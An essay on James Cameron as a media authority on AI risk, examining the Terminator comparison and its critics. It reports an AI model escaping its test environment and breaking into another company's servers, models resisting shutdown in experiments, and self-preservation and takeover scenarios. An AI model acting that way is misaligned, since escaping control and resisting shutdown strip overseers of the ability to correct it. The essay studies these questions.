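# James Cameron as a media authority on AI risk, and his critics

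## Why journalists ask James Cameron about AI

James Cameron is the Canadian director of *Titanic* (1997), the *Avatar* films and two films about a war between people and machines. In *The Terminator* (1984), which he also co-wrote, the United States has handed its whole defence system to Skynet, a military computer network. Adomonline's *How 1984's The Terminator predicted our AI fears* places the handover between 1984 and 2029. Skynet becomes self-aware and starts a nuclear war, and the survivors fight its robots for decades. By 2029 they have nearly won under a leader named John Connor, so Skynet sends a cyborg assassin, played by Arnold Schwarzenegger, back to 1984 to kill Connor's mother, Sarah, before he is born. In the sequel, *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991), Skynet goes online on 4 August 1997, becomes self-aware on 29 August and attacks Russia to provoke a counterstrike on the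 United States, and three billion people die. Sarah Connor and a second Terminator, this one on her side, spend the film trying to prevent this.

Reporters now ask Cameron about both AI safety and AI ethics, sometimes in the same interview, though he works in neither research field. AI safety covers the risk that AI systems will act against human intentions, with consequences as severe as human extinction. AI ethics covers harms from how people build and use AI, such as surveillance, discrimination and lost work.

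### Three interviews about something else

The best-known exchange took place in Ottawa on 18 July 2023. Cameron was there for an exhibit about his deep-sea dives, which had opened on 5 June (Faces Magazine, *James Cameron's Deepsea Challenger is on display in Ottawa until September 5th*), and for a televised talk with his mentor, the undersea explorer Joe MacInnis. A month earlier, OceanGate's tourist submersible *Titan* had imploded on a dive to the wreck of the *Titanic*. On the day of the talk, Bloomberg reported Cameron's call for rules on such vessels (Kane, 2023, *James Cameron says the Titan disaster is a 'gut punch'*).

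According to Mediaite's *James Cameron Believes AI Can Spark a 'Nuclear Arms Race'*, the CTV News correspondent Vassy Kapelos interviewed Cameron mostly about the deep sea and raised AI only at the end. She said that *The Terminator* had once seemed a fantasy, but that most of the "so-called godfathers of AI" now spoke of a risk of human extinction, and asked whether he shared their concern. The nickname usually refers to Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio had both warned of extinction that spring, but LeCun had not. Cameron replied that he "absolutely" shared the concern, and added, "I warned you guys in 1984, and you didn't listen." He then talked about AI weapons. Kapelos next asked whether he would make a film written by an AI, a topical question while Hollywood's writers and actors were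 on strike. He was much less worried about that.

In August 2025, around the eightieth anniversary of the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, Cameron was promoting *Ghosts of Hiroshima*, a book by Charles Pellegrino that he plans to film. On 3 August NTI, a non-profit group that works to reduce nuclear danger, put him on a panel with its chief executive, Ernest Moniz. *Rolling Stone* interviewed him about the book and, according to Dexerto's *James Cameron is still fearful of a "Terminator-style apocalypse"*, also asked him about AI. The question was closer to the topic than the one in Ottawa, since Skynet starts a nuclear war. He answered that there was "still a danger of a Terminator-style apocalypse" if armed forces connected AI to their nuclear systems. The Daily Beast's *James Cameron Says AI May Cause 'Terminator-Style' Nuclear Apocalypse* focused on that answer, and its illustration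 showed him in front of a nuclear explosion.

Two months later he spoke to *7.30*, a current affairs programme on Australia's ABC, to promote a one-week return of *Avatar: The Way of Water* to cinemas. He called the re-release "a shameless ploy to get more money". Ferguson and Freri's written version of the interview, *James Cameron opens up on AI, future Terminator films*, begins with the words "I warned you guys" and reaches *Avatar* only after several paragraphs on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work) and weapons. He also told them that he was struggling to write a new *Terminator* story "that won't be obsolete in a year". Film reporters therefore have a second reason to ask him about AI, because his answer may include news of the next *Terminator* sequel.

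Journalists interviewed Cameron because of the exhibit, the book and the re-release, and AI came up as well. The Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group, invited him because of AI itself. In October 2024 it held a summit in Washington on a national strategy for AI-enabled robots, and *James Cameron* (Wolters, 2024) lists a special video message from him among the summit's contributions.

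### How the 1984 line travelled

In Mediaite's transcript, Cameron agrees with the scientists and immediately jokes about 1984. CTV's article, *'I warned you guys in 1984,' 'Terminator' filmmaker James Cameron says*, separated the two remarks with narration and used the joke in its headline. The joke then circulated on its own. By 19 July, an account called Film Updates had posted it on X without the comment about the scientists. Al-Sibai's *James Cameron Says He Tried to Warn Us About AI* embedded that post and called the remark an "I told you so". On 20 July, Williams (2023), in *James Cameron "Warned" Us in 1984 About AI Dangers*, counted Cameron among "certain authorities on the subject".

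Some outlets changed the context of Cameron's "I warned you guys in 1984" line as well as its emphasis. GamesRadar+'s *James Cameron has the final word on AI* moves it to the end of his answer, after an ellipsis, where it sounds like the conclusion of an argument about weapons. The fuller quotation in PC Gamer's *Terminator creator James Cameron says AI isn't going to take over Hollywood* has it at the start, before he had argued anything. Latin Post's *Terminator Director James Cameron on AI* (2023) applied the line to the use of AI to replace film extras. The Daily Wire's *'I Warned You Guys In 1984!'* likewise had him "unleash" on AI in film, though the article below the headline reported his doubt that writers had much to fear. Kapelos had asked him about extinction, and on the subject of these last two headlines his view was close to the opposite of a warning.

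My Modern Met's *'Terminator' Director James Cameron Playfully Reminds Us That He Warned Us* describes Cameron's line about having warned people in 1984 as delivered "with a touch of humor". Humor is easily lost in a headline, and the line continued to circulate. When the *Rolling Stone* interview appeared two years later, GamesRadar+'s *James Cameron thinks AI "superintelligence" is one of three "existential threats"* included the line among the new quotations, though it noted that he had said it before. By October 2025, Cameron was repeating it himself.

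### "Skynet Day"

In July 2026, the Associated Press published an article about Cameron's warnings without any new comment from him. An OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company, and "Skynet Day" had become a nickname for 22 July. The article, *James Cameron tried to warn us* (Kellman and Bahr, 2026), opens with "To be fair, James Cameron did warn us" and quotes him twice. One quotation comes from the 2023 CTV interview. The other, that "the Skynet problem" is "an actual thing", comes from a 2024 video, most likely the message to the Washington summit.

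The rest of the article is more careful than its opening. Kellman and Bahr write that the Skynet of the films is not imminent and that Cameron probably did not intend *The Terminator* as a warning. *Fortune* still ran their text under a headline saying he had tried to warn people. The television station ABC7 ran the same text under the headline *For some, so-called 'Skynet Day' came too close to sci-fi*, which does not mention Cameron.

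The date is doubtful too. According to Reuters reporting quoted in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, the agent began its escape on 9 July and attacked Hugging Face on 11 July. OpenAI made this public on Tuesday 21 July, before the AP article appeared. "Skynet Day" therefore marks the alarm, eleven days after the break-in. OECD's *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (2026), an entry in the intergovernmental economic organisation's database of AI incidents, repeats the nickname and wrongly gives 22 July as the day of the hack. The entry's summary is labelled "AI generated" and carries a notice that it does not represent the organisation's official views. The error is small, but it shows how a mistake can spread with a film reference once the reference becomes the name of the event.

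Similar articles followed within days. *8 Hollywood films where AI is front and centre* (South China Morning Post, 2026), another AP article, listed films that "strikingly foretell" the technology's consequences and named Cameron in its summary. On 3 August, *Quote of the day by filmmaker James Cameron on AI* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) featured his remark about art. Three years earlier, during the Hollywood strikes, the public radio broadcaster Michigan Public (2023) had published an article on AI as a film villain, with HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), as an early example. Journalists explain AI through films whether or not Cameron is available, and he made the best-known one and still gives interviews about it.

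### Why him

The only reason on the record for asking Cameron about AI is that he made the film, which Kapelos mentioned in her question. Reason's *The Terminator* (2024) says AI has "long" been synonymous with Skynet for anyone who follows popular culture. A reporter who mentions Skynet therefore has less to explain. Headline writers seem to rely on the same association. CTV, PC Gamer, Latin Post and My Modern Met all introduced Cameron as the *Terminator* director, filmmaker or creator, as did Blaze Media's *'The Terminator' creator warns*, and none of those headlines mentions a submersible or a company board.

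The other reasons are inferences from the coverage. Cameron appears to be quotable, since outlets have repeated one of his sentences over three years and a technology site used him for a quote of the day. His reputation as an engineer probably helps. My Modern Met found his answer on AI unsurprising from a man "always up on cutting-edge technology", and Al-Sibai tied the AI remark to his comments on the *Titan* a few weeks earlier. Since 2024 he has also sat on the board of Stability AI, a maker of generative AI (AI that produces text, images, sound or video), and The A.V. Club mentioned that appointment when introducing his *Rolling Stone* remarks. CTV's question came a year before the appointment, so the board seat cannot explain it.

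Meyer recalls in *Maybe James Cameron Should Rewatch Terminator Before He Embraces AI* that Schwarzenegger has also said the film's premise is "becoming a reality". He too was promoting something at the time, in his case a book, but he has no reputation for engineering. One case proves little, but it suggests that a connection to the film is enough to get the remark into print, and that Cameron's engineering reputation and board seat mainly affect how seriously people take it afterwards.

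### What he is an authority on

Cameron was a well-informed source on the *Titan* by ordinary standards. He told ABC News in June 2023, in an interview which the Western Standard transcribed, that he had made 33 dives to the *Titanic* and had calculated that he had spent more time on the ship than its captain. Romey (2023), in *Bob Ballard and James Cameron on what we can learn from Titan*, ranks him with Ballard, the wreck's discoverer, as one of the two people who have spent longest exploring it. Cameron also knew submersible engineering. The Natural History Museum of Los Angeles County's *Pressure* credits him with co-designing and co-engineering the *Deepsea Challenger*, in which he made the first solo dive to the deepest point of the ocean in 2012. OceanGate's co-founder Guillermo Sohnlein, who had left the company by then, disputed his criticism and called the *Titan*'s development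 programme "very robust". But he too counted Cameron among the experts, referring to "any expert who weighs in on this, including Mr. Cameron" (93Q Country, *Titanic submersible implosion*).

He has no comparable expertise in AI. He has published no research in the field and built no AI system that anyone cites. According to The A.V. Club, he said in the *Rolling Stone* interview that he was trying to learn the tools of generative AI so that he could use them in his own work. Knowing the tools as a user helps him discuss how films get made, but it is little help in judging whether a superintelligence would escape control or how likely an AI-driven nuclear war is. Designing a pressure hull may teach a person to respect the ways complicated machines kill people, and perhaps to distrust companies in a hurry, but it doesn't teach how neural networks behave.

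The main reply to the mockery is that Cameron's answer on CTV did not depend on any such knowledge. The fullest example of the mockery is The Mary Sue's *James Cameron Is Taking Credit for Warning Everyone About AI Because 'Terminator'*, an affectionate piece that credits him with a "healthy ego" and points out that the theme he was claiming is decades older than his film. *Westworld* had robots killing amusement park guests in 1973, and *Blade Runner*, based on a 1968 novel, came out in 1982. The film history is right, but the article overlooks part of the interview, even though it quotes the relevant words. Kapelos had raised both the film and the scientists, and Cameron began by siding with the scientists. He was endorsing their judgement and joking about his own part. His endorsement is not extra evidence that they are correct, and readers who want the evidence have to go to Hinton and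 Bengio. The Mary Sue ends by conceding that he is "not wrong" in anything it quotes.

The defence is weaker for 2025. Ferguson and Freri's article puts "I warned you guys" at the top, with no mention of scientists nearby, and supports the warning with Cameron's own comparison between the present and what was science fiction when he made the film.

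## What "The Terminator" warned of, and whether it fits real AI

Cameron made a better argument than the joke about 1984 in the same ABC interview. He told Ferguson and Freri that it had once been science fiction for countries to race each other in AI and connect it to their weapons and "their nuclear command and control". "It's not science fiction anymore," he said. The strongest version of his claim doesn't depend on the cyborg or the time travel. In 1984, when nobody could have built such a system, he made a film in which a government trusts an AI with its nuclear weapons and loses control of the AI. Governments now have AI that they could plausibly use this way, and competition with rivals gives them a motive to do so.

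The evidence supports Cameron if he meant that governments could now build a Skynet, but not if he meant that they already have. The military systems that Kellman and Bahr describe are Israel's Gospel, which suggests targets for strikes, and Lavender, which ranks people from 0 to 100 by how likely they are to be militants. Neither controls a nuclear weapon, and the Israeli military says that its analysts and officers examine the targets themselves. Vice's *Terminator Got the AI Takeover Wrong* mentions something closer to Skynet, a Stanford study in which almost all the chatbots tended to escalate crises, even as far as launching nuclear weapons, but these were tests and the chatbots had no real forces under their command.

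Cameron's remark "I warned you guys" is fair only if he intended "The Terminator" as a warning about AI and the danger it shows resembles the real one.

### From a fever dream to a nuclear war

In BFI's *The Terminator came to me in a dream*, Cameron recalls lying in a cheap guesthouse in Rome in 1981 with a fever and dreaming of a chrome skeleton that came out of a fire. His account of the dream includes no computer network or war. When he woke, he drew the skeleton on hotel stationery. In the first sketch it is cut in half at the waist and drags itself over a tiled floor with a kitchen knife. In the second it threatens a woman who is crawling. He says the drawings became the film's finale almost exactly, apart from the knife.

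*The Terminator* sounds like a horror film, and Cameron agrees that it was one. He told the BFI that its killer owed as much to the slasher films of the late 1970s as to science fiction. In 2024 he went further in Hewitt's interview for *Empire*, calling the film "just a science-fiction version of Halloween".

Cameron added the war to the story later, partly for reasons of money. He told the screenwriting teacher Syd Field, in Field's *James Cameron Terminator 2*, that he had expected to raise at most three or four million dollars, so he needed a story set in the present with only glimpses of an expensive future. He thought of someone whose actions now decide what happens later, and chose the most extreme example he could find, a nineteen-year-old waitress and a world destroyed by nuclear war.

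Still, Cameron feared nuclear war. When the BFI's interviewer asked whether he had thought a nuclear exchange inevitable, he said it had seemed "very possible, even likely, given enough time", and that the people around him had seemed delusional for carrying on as if the threat did not exist. The fear went back to his childhood. The opening of Rebecca Keegan's biography of him, which the bookseller Powell's reproduces, describes him finding a pamphlet about fallout shelters on his parents' coffee table in 1962, the year of the Cuban missile crisis, when he was eight.

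AI is harder to find in what Cameron said at the time. The best evidence is an on-set interview in the science-fiction magazine *Starlog*, published as *Ending The Terminator* (Cleaver, 1984). "We are very close to creating thinking machines," he said, adding that such a development "could be perverted in the future into a machine like the Terminator". He said the story was meant to entertain, but he also hoped audiences would think about "what we may be creating".

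This counts in Cameron's favour and weakens the AP's doubts about his intentions. Kellman and Bahr contrast him with Kathryn Bigelow, whose nuclear weapons film *A House of Dynamite* (2025) they do regard as an alarm, and they point to the fever dream. But the dream only explains where he got the skeleton. Gale Anne Hurd, who produced and co-wrote *The Terminator*, told Cleaver that the script was finished in May 1982, so Cameron had months of writing in which to give the film a point. Hurd described it as cautionary in 2024, according to Bangor University's *The Terminator at 40* (2024).

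Cameron's warning in *Starlog* was small, however. He worried that somebody might pervert the technology into a killer like the cyborg, but he did not mention nuclear weapons or a defence network that turns on its owners. A month later, in Cleaver's second *Starlog* article, he drew a more general lesson from the film, that what individuals do has consequences for the future. He also said that a film-maker's greatest goal is to entertain.

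By 1991 Cameron said his subject was nuclear war. "I've tried to make people think about the unthinkable nuclear war," he said in a book on the making of *Terminator 2*, and he described the action as a sugar coating. Brians (1995), in *Terminator vs. Terminator*, quotes the remark and accepts it for the sequel, in which the heroes try to stop the war, but not for the first film. Brians, a professor of English who studied nuclear war in fiction, argues that *The Terminator* treats the war as inevitable. He saw the film in a cinema in 1984, among a mostly young audience who cheered for the Terminator. Cameron's complaint that people "didn't listen" is a little unfair to them, since on Brians's reading the film never suggested that anyone could prevent the war.

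Cameron's later explanations put less emphasis on AI. In a passage from Keegan's 2010 biography quoted by CBR, he says the films are "not really about the human race getting killed by future machines" but about people who lose their humanity and brutalise each other, with the police as his example. He repeated the idea to The Ringer for its 2021 oral history of *Terminator 2*. He also said there that AI had been "a fantasy like HAL 9000" when the film came out, and that other films had predicted AI's rise while his "just jumped on that bandwagon".

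The idea behind Skynet is older than "The Terminator". In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), which Adomonline calls a forerunner of Skynet, the American government entrusts its whole defence to a supercomputer. The computer becomes sentient, joins forces with its Soviet counterpart and threatens humanity with nuclear destruction unless it submits. Brians thinks Cameron borrowed Skynet from the film version, in which case the strongest form of Cameron's claim rests on an idea that wasn't his.

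Cameron therefore did warn people about thinking machines in 1984, briefly and in a magazine for enthusiasts, and about nuclear war in 1991. His plots joined the two dangers, but he didn't tell anyone in these early interviews to keep AI away from nuclear weapons. He was still treating the two separately in 2024, when *Empire* asked him about 2029, the year the war in the films is at its height. He talked about the size of the American and Russian arsenals and about human stupidity, then said, presumably as a joke, "So maybe AI can come along and help us."

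### Why Skynet attacks

Whether "The Terminator" describes the danger of AI accurately doesn't depend on what Cameron intended. Researchers have mostly said that it is inaccurate. They criticize the film and its use in the press, and few of them mention Cameron.

One common objection is about motive. In 2018 the author and podcaster Sam Harris interviewed Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI safety. Harris dismissed as a straw man "the Terminator scenario", in which AI becomes spontaneously malicious and sends armies of robots against humanity. Yudkowsky agreed that nobody sensible on his side of the argument expected computers to develop a desire to hurt people for no reason.

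People like Yudkowsky expect instrumental convergence, meaning that an AI with almost any goal has reason to protect itself and gain power. Suppose a company gives an AI the job of running a railway on time. The AI can't run the trains if someone switches it off, so staying on helps it do the job, as does controlling the electricity supply. If the AI plans well and its goals don't include accepting being switched off, it may resist the people who try, without any feelings about them. The same reasoning applies to an AI that designs drugs or trades shares.

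The exchange between Harris and Yudkowsky appears in a 2022 post on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, by a pseudonymous writer, skluug, who admits to having no relevant expertise. Skluug argues that Skynet does not hate anybody and that the critics have misremembered the film.

The dialogue mostly bears this out. In the 1984 film the explanation comes from Kyle Reese, the soldier whom the resistance sends back to protect Sarah Connor. He says the defence computers were new, powerful and "trusted to run it all". People gave Skynet its power, so it did not have to seize any. Reese continues, "They say it got smart, a new order of intelligence." He is repeating what others have told him, and he doesn't know why it happened. Then, he says, Skynet saw "all people as a threat", and "not just the ones on the other side". A system whose job was to watch for enemies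 had begun to treat its own side as enemies too. Skynet also had little time to develop a grudge, because it "decided our fate in a microsecond".

The sequel adds an attempt to switch Skynet off, which Reese never mentions. Schwarzenegger's character says the system goes online and "Human decisions are removed from strategic defense". Skynet learns quickly and becomes self-aware. It fights back only after people panic and "try to pull the plug".

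According to skluug, both speeches describe self-preservation, and both are cases of instrumental convergence. Adomonline sees two different motives, with the Skynet of 1984 taking its programming too far and the Skynet of 1991 acting like a selfish person. The first resembles the careless design that the philosopher Nick Bostrom worries about. Reese's line allows either interpretation because he doesn't say whether people were a threat to Skynet or to whatever Skynet had orders to defend.

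Skluug is right about hatred in the film, and Harris is wrong. The larger claim is less secure, because in instrumental convergence survival is a means to some other goal, and we don't learn Skynet's goal from either speech. An AI that wanted only to live would behave the same way. HAL 9000, which the post also discusses, is a better example because its goal is clear. It turns on its crew when they discuss shutting it down, because it believes that would endanger the mission. The *Terminator* films also make Skynet's self-awareness the turning point, whereas the railway AI could resist its operators without being aware of anything.

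### Whether an AI would want to survive

The gap in Skynet's motive matters because of a separate objection about instinct. *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), an essay by LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, argues that people evolved a survival instinct, which leads to the impulse to dominate others, and that AI has neither because it never had to evolve.

This is a good reply to the film if Skynet has an animal's will to live. It is a weaker reply to instrumental convergence, which does not depend on instinct. The railway AI did not evolve and does not fear death, but it would still have a reason to avoid being shut down, because it could not keep to its timetable if it were off.

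In experiments by Palisade Research and other AI safety groups, which Vice describes, some advanced models resisted attempts to shut them down. Palisade calls this a "survival drive", meaning a tendency to stay in operation to complete an assigned goal, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. These results make LeCun's step from "it did not evolve" to "it will not protect itself" look doubtful, although the models resisted only some of the time and in situations that researchers had set up. The experiments do not challenge the second half of his argument, because avoiding shutdown to finish a task does not show a wish to rule over people.

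### The objections of 2019

Other critics said that nobody could build anything like Skynet. When *Terminator: Dark Fate* reached cinemas in 2019, Yoshua Bengio complained in BBC News' *Why Terminator* that the films were "not coherent with the current understanding of how AI systems are built". He thought that superintelligence was very far away and that there might be fundamental obstacles to getting much beyond human intelligence. He said the best systems of the day could not have controlled the body of a mouse. Edward Grefenstette, then a research scientist at Facebook, said of uncontrollable, all-powerful AI, "that's not going to happen". He argued that recent progress had been in very specific skills within controlled domains, so it was unrealistic to worry about machines with enough general intelligence to act beyond their makers' control.

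This was a reasonable description of AI in 2019. The systems the BBC had in mind could play Go or recognise a face, but struggled to do more than one such thing well. Bengio's point about how AI is built was perhaps too harsh even then. In *Terminator 2*, Skynet grows out of a neural-network chip, and Bengio won his Turing Award for work on neural networks. Hinton enjoyed the first film when it came out and, according to a *New Yorker* profile that Adomonline cites, was pleased to see his then unfashionable field treated as promising.

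The forecasts have held up poorly. In May 2023 Bengio, Hinton and hundreds of others signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio has said that ChatGPT, released six months earlier, persuaded him that human-level AI might be much closer than he had assumed. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer designs for AI. He changed his mind about how soon AI could become dangerous, but he may still find Skynet a poor picture of it. LeCun remains a sceptic, so the authority of the "godfathers of AI" cannot settle the question.

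The OpenAI model's break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is hard to reconcile with Grefenstette's position. He had said that AI would stay within controlled domains and that acting beyond its makers' control would take a general intelligence, then nowhere in sight. This model left its controlled domain, whether or not it was as intelligent as a person. Logan Graham, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests models for dangerous abilities, called the break-in "the first true AI safety incident".

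The break-in is much weaker support for the film's scenario. Skynet's defining acts are deciding that all people are a threat and starting a war, and the OpenAI model did neither. A break-in at a software company is also not evidence about whether armed forces will give an AI control of nuclear weapons, the part of the story Cameron now stresses. Bengio's remark about the mouse concerned robot bodies, and neither the escape nor the shutdown experiments involved robots.

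### Time travel, a fair fight and a single machine

skluug, who defends the comparison, readily concedes that AI risk doesn't involve time travel but considers this beside the point, because someone who asks whether AI risk is like *The Terminator* is asking about machines that exterminate humanity.

The war is a more serious difference. In the film, people hold out for decades and almost win, and the machines never do anything especially clever. People who fear superintelligence expect a more one-sided conflict. A superintelligent machine would presumably not lose to guerrillas, or would avoid any war it could lose. skluug suspects the film gives humans a chance because there would be no film otherwise, and concludes that the danger should be described as "worse than Terminator".

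In the sequel, Skynet starts a nuclear war 25 days after it first goes online, and it acts alone. This resembles the "fast takeoff" that Yudkowsky and Bostrom have described, in which one system quickly becomes powerful enough to threaten everyone. Others who work on AI risk think a different course is more likely. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has sketched a future in which people come to rely on many AI systems, some of which seek influence because it is useful for almost any goal. When the systems fail, society breaks down, but the systems keep their influence.

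Dylan Matthews, a journalist at Vox, used Christiano's work in an article arguing that an AI disaster would not look like *The Terminator*. He took "influence" to mean persuasion. Christiano replied that he had meant power over resources in general, with control of the military as a central example, and that this scenario "really is more like Terminator" than Matthews had suggested. A commenter under skluug's post, evidently Matthews, accepted the correction and admitted that he had not seen the film for a while.

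So even Christiano's version may end with machines in command of armies, but they get there differently than in Cameron's. Skynet is one computer that a government switches on in August, and its operators notice within weeks that something is wrong and know which machine to shut down. In Christiano's scenario, people depend on many systems that they have reasons to keep running, and there may be no single machine to switch off.

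## Whether the film comparison misleads or distracts the public

AI researchers and writers have two conflicting complaints about how the *Terminator* comparison affects the public. Some think it makes people so worried about killer machines that they overlook the harm AI already does. Others think it makes people laugh at a danger they ought to take seriously. Talk of Skynet should raise fear of extinction and lower concern about present harms if the first group is right, but lower fear of extinction if the second is. Each could happen to different people, but they can't both be the main effect on the public.

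### Too frightening or too silly

In BBC News's 2019 article on *Terminator: Dark Fate*, Bengio said that people should worry more about how humans abuse the power AI offers. Joanna Bryson, who then led an AI research group at the University of Bath, said AI was "already helping us destroy our democracies". The article's examples included deepfakes, which are convincing fake videos of real people, and the use of face recognition to track Uighurs in China. Bryson was still glad if the film got people thinking about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision.

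Phaedra Boinodiris, who leads IBM Consulting's work on trustworthy AI, made the complaint about distraction more directly. She told Gomstyn and Jonker, who write for IBM's website, that audiences may come away believing "only Skynet and HAL" can do harm. The article names biased output as one of the real dangers. Boinodiris may be right, but IBM has an interest in which dangers its customers think about, because it sells software for managing such risks and advertises it on the same page.

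Other critics object to talk of extinction in general, not just to film comparisons. *Nature*'s editors wrote in 2023 that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". *Big bang, low bar* quotes this line and disputes the editorial. A humanities scholar interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* made a milder point. The scholar said that vivid stories make artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most intellectual work that people can do) "a very easy thing to talk about", but that this doesn't mean it is the greatest risk.

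The journalist Kelsey Piper had the opposite worry. When she discussed AI risk on the podcast *The Weeds* in March 2021, the host, Matt Yglesias, played a clip from *Terminator 2* and asked whether the danger was "for real". skluug quotes her reply that science fiction had "sort of damaged" work on AI risk. She said people think of robots that loathe humanity and a lone time traveller, and decide that the whole idea is ridiculous.

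### Terminator stills

Both sides of the debate over AI risk dislike the use of Terminator stills in news coverage. BBC News reported that outlets had repeatedly used them to illustrate fairly small advances in AI. Bryson said she skipped over them like adverts, and Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, assumed they were clickbait. Bryson wanted journalists to show the cubicles of the people who develop AI, because she thought the press treated AI as if it had been dug out of the ground or found on Mars. Yudkowsky, whose fears are much closer to the film's plot, told Sam Harris that people "on all sides of this issue" were annoyed with journalists who put a Terminator on every article.

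The BBC illustrated these complaints with two Terminator pictures, then asked readers to be honest about whether they would have clicked without a killer robot. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article *How science-fiction tropes shape military AI* also includes a picture of a Terminator, near a quote from Timnit Gebru, a researcher known for her work on bias, who says pop culture has "this huge power to shape peoples' thinking".

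A still from The Terminator is probably more misleading than a quotation from Cameron. It shows a metal body, often with a gun, even when the article is about software that reads X-rays, and readers see it before they read the text. Cameron at least makes a claim that a journalist can question or put in context.

### The case for using the film

skluug suspects that most people who reject the comparison do so because they don't want to sound crazy. The trouble, on this view, is that *The Terminator* sounds crazy largely because an AI exterminates humanity in it, and that is the very thing these people are warning about. If they say the danger is nothing like the film and then describe something that sounds exactly like it, listeners will wonder whether they have misunderstood or whether the speaker is hiding something. skluug would rather admit that the idea sounds strange, with some humour,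 and stand by it. Cameron did roughly this on CTV when he agreed with the scientists and then joked about 1984.

The post also called the denials dishonest, a charge its author later sensibly softened. The film resembles the feared danger in some ways but not others, and a person can stress the differences in good faith. The practical argument still holds, at least for listeners who are already thinking of Skynet. It is less persuasive for an official or engineer with two minutes to decide whether the subject is serious.

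skluug's main example of fiction doing some good comes from the philosopher Toby Ord. People saw news of a comet hitting Jupiter, and then two films about impacts on Earth, *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, "made quite a splash in the public consciousness". This coincided with political support for asteroid defence, which stayed bipartisan. The films had help, though, because a real comet had just hit a real planet. With AI the film came four decades before the nearest equivalent, which is probably the break-in at Hugging Face. Ord himself was not optimistic about repeating the success with other risks.

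Despite its doubts about AI films, Gomstyn and Jonker's article gives a more direct example. In *WarGames* (1983), a teenager gets into a military supercomputer and nearly starts a world war. The film persuaded President Reagan to begin work that led to a national policy on protecting government networks. It had this effect through one viewer, the president, so the example provides little evidence about how films change everyone else's opinions.

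*The Terminator* has also supplied a term for a policy debate. In January 2016 General Paul Selva, then the second-highest officer in the US armed forces, told an audience at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, that the world would soon face the "Terminator Conundrum". Garamone's *Vice Chairman* reported the speech for the military's own website. Kellman and Bahr explain the conundrum as the problem of machines that can decide who lives or dies, and act on the decision, before people have agreed on the rules. Breaking Defense's *The Terminator Conundrum* (2016), which ran under a still of a robot army, quotes Selva as asking, "Where do we want to cross that line, and who crosses that first?" Later that year he said that governments should examine the laws that might restrain such weapons, but that "there will be violators" (Washington Examiner, *Terminator conundrum*).

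Selva's "Terminator conundrum" concerns killer robots but not a rebellion like Skynet's, and it would arise even if every weapon obeyed its owner. The nickname didn't stop him from asking a precise question about law, but it is hard to tell whether the name helped anyone answer the question. New Paradigms Forum's *AI, Human-Machine Interaction, and Autonomous Weapons* says that debates on these weapons "have to struggle through endless Terminator tropes" and attributes this problem to activists.

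The defence analyst Paul Scharre is one of the few people in this argument who name Cameron. In a passage from his book quoted by the Estonian think tank ICDS (2018), he wonders how the debate on autonomous weapons would differ if Cameron had never made the films, and whether people would fear such machines at all.

### Experiments on films and headlines

The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested part of Scharre's question in an experiment they published in 2018 and describe in an article for Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans what they thought of autonomous weapons and which popular science fiction they had seen, including films with killer robots. Half answered the film questions first, so they had science fiction in mind when they were asked about the weapons. Young and Carpenter also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots"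 made a difference.

Neither the label nor the order of the questions made a significant difference across the whole sample. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons. Answering the film questions first strengthened that opposition, but only among the keenest fans. When respondents explained their fears in their own words, few mentioned science fiction. An earlier survey by Carpenter also found that the phrase "killer robots" didn't change support for a campaign to ban the weapons, though the phrase did seem to affect how the media covered the campaign.

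This experiment comes closer than other public opinion research to testing the film comparison, and it suggests that a passing mention of *The Terminator* changes few minds. But it can't settle Scharre's question. Young and Carpenter couldn't make people forget the films they had already seen, and most Americans had seen some. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2016 CBS News survey in which only 19% had seen none of several AI films such as *The Terminator*. The result for fans is also ambiguous, because people who already distrust military robots may enjoy films about them. Finally, the experiment measured opinions on weapons, not on extinction or surveillance.

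*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments from 2024 that tested the distraction objection. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, one group about AI as a threat to humanity, another about its present harms and the third about its benefits. A control group saw no headlines. The 10,800 participants, of whom 1,500 were British and the rest American, then rated, depending on the experiment, whether AI could cause various effects, how likely those effects were, and how much they would matter.

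The headlines about catastrophe modestly raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause an existential disaster, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capacity to cause present harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and by a smaller and less certain amount in the third. Bias, misinformation and lost jobs remained people's main concerns even after they had read these headlines.

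One contrary result gives the distraction objection weak support. In the second experiment, people who had read the catastrophe headlines thought present harms would matter less, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they had run, and the third and largest experiment did not reproduce it.

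Hoes and Gilardi measured only what readers worried about after seeing five headlines. A critic may care more about what newspapers print and what governments spend their time on, and that version of the objection is harder to test. A reader can worry about two issues at once more easily than an editor can put both at the top of the front page.

The experiments also tested news, not films, although Hoes blurred the difference when she announced the results. In a social media post quoted in *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, she said people put current threats ahead of "sci-fi doom", but participants had read real news copy that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of *The New York Times*. The experiments therefore don't refute Piper. They show that a sober warning of catastrophe can increase concern, whereas Piper was talking about what happens when the audience thinks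 of killer robots and time travel.

To measure Cameron's effect, researchers would have to give people the same article with and without his line about 1984, and preferably a third version in which Hinton gives the warning. Neither pair of researchers did this, so their results are only indirect evidence of his effect.

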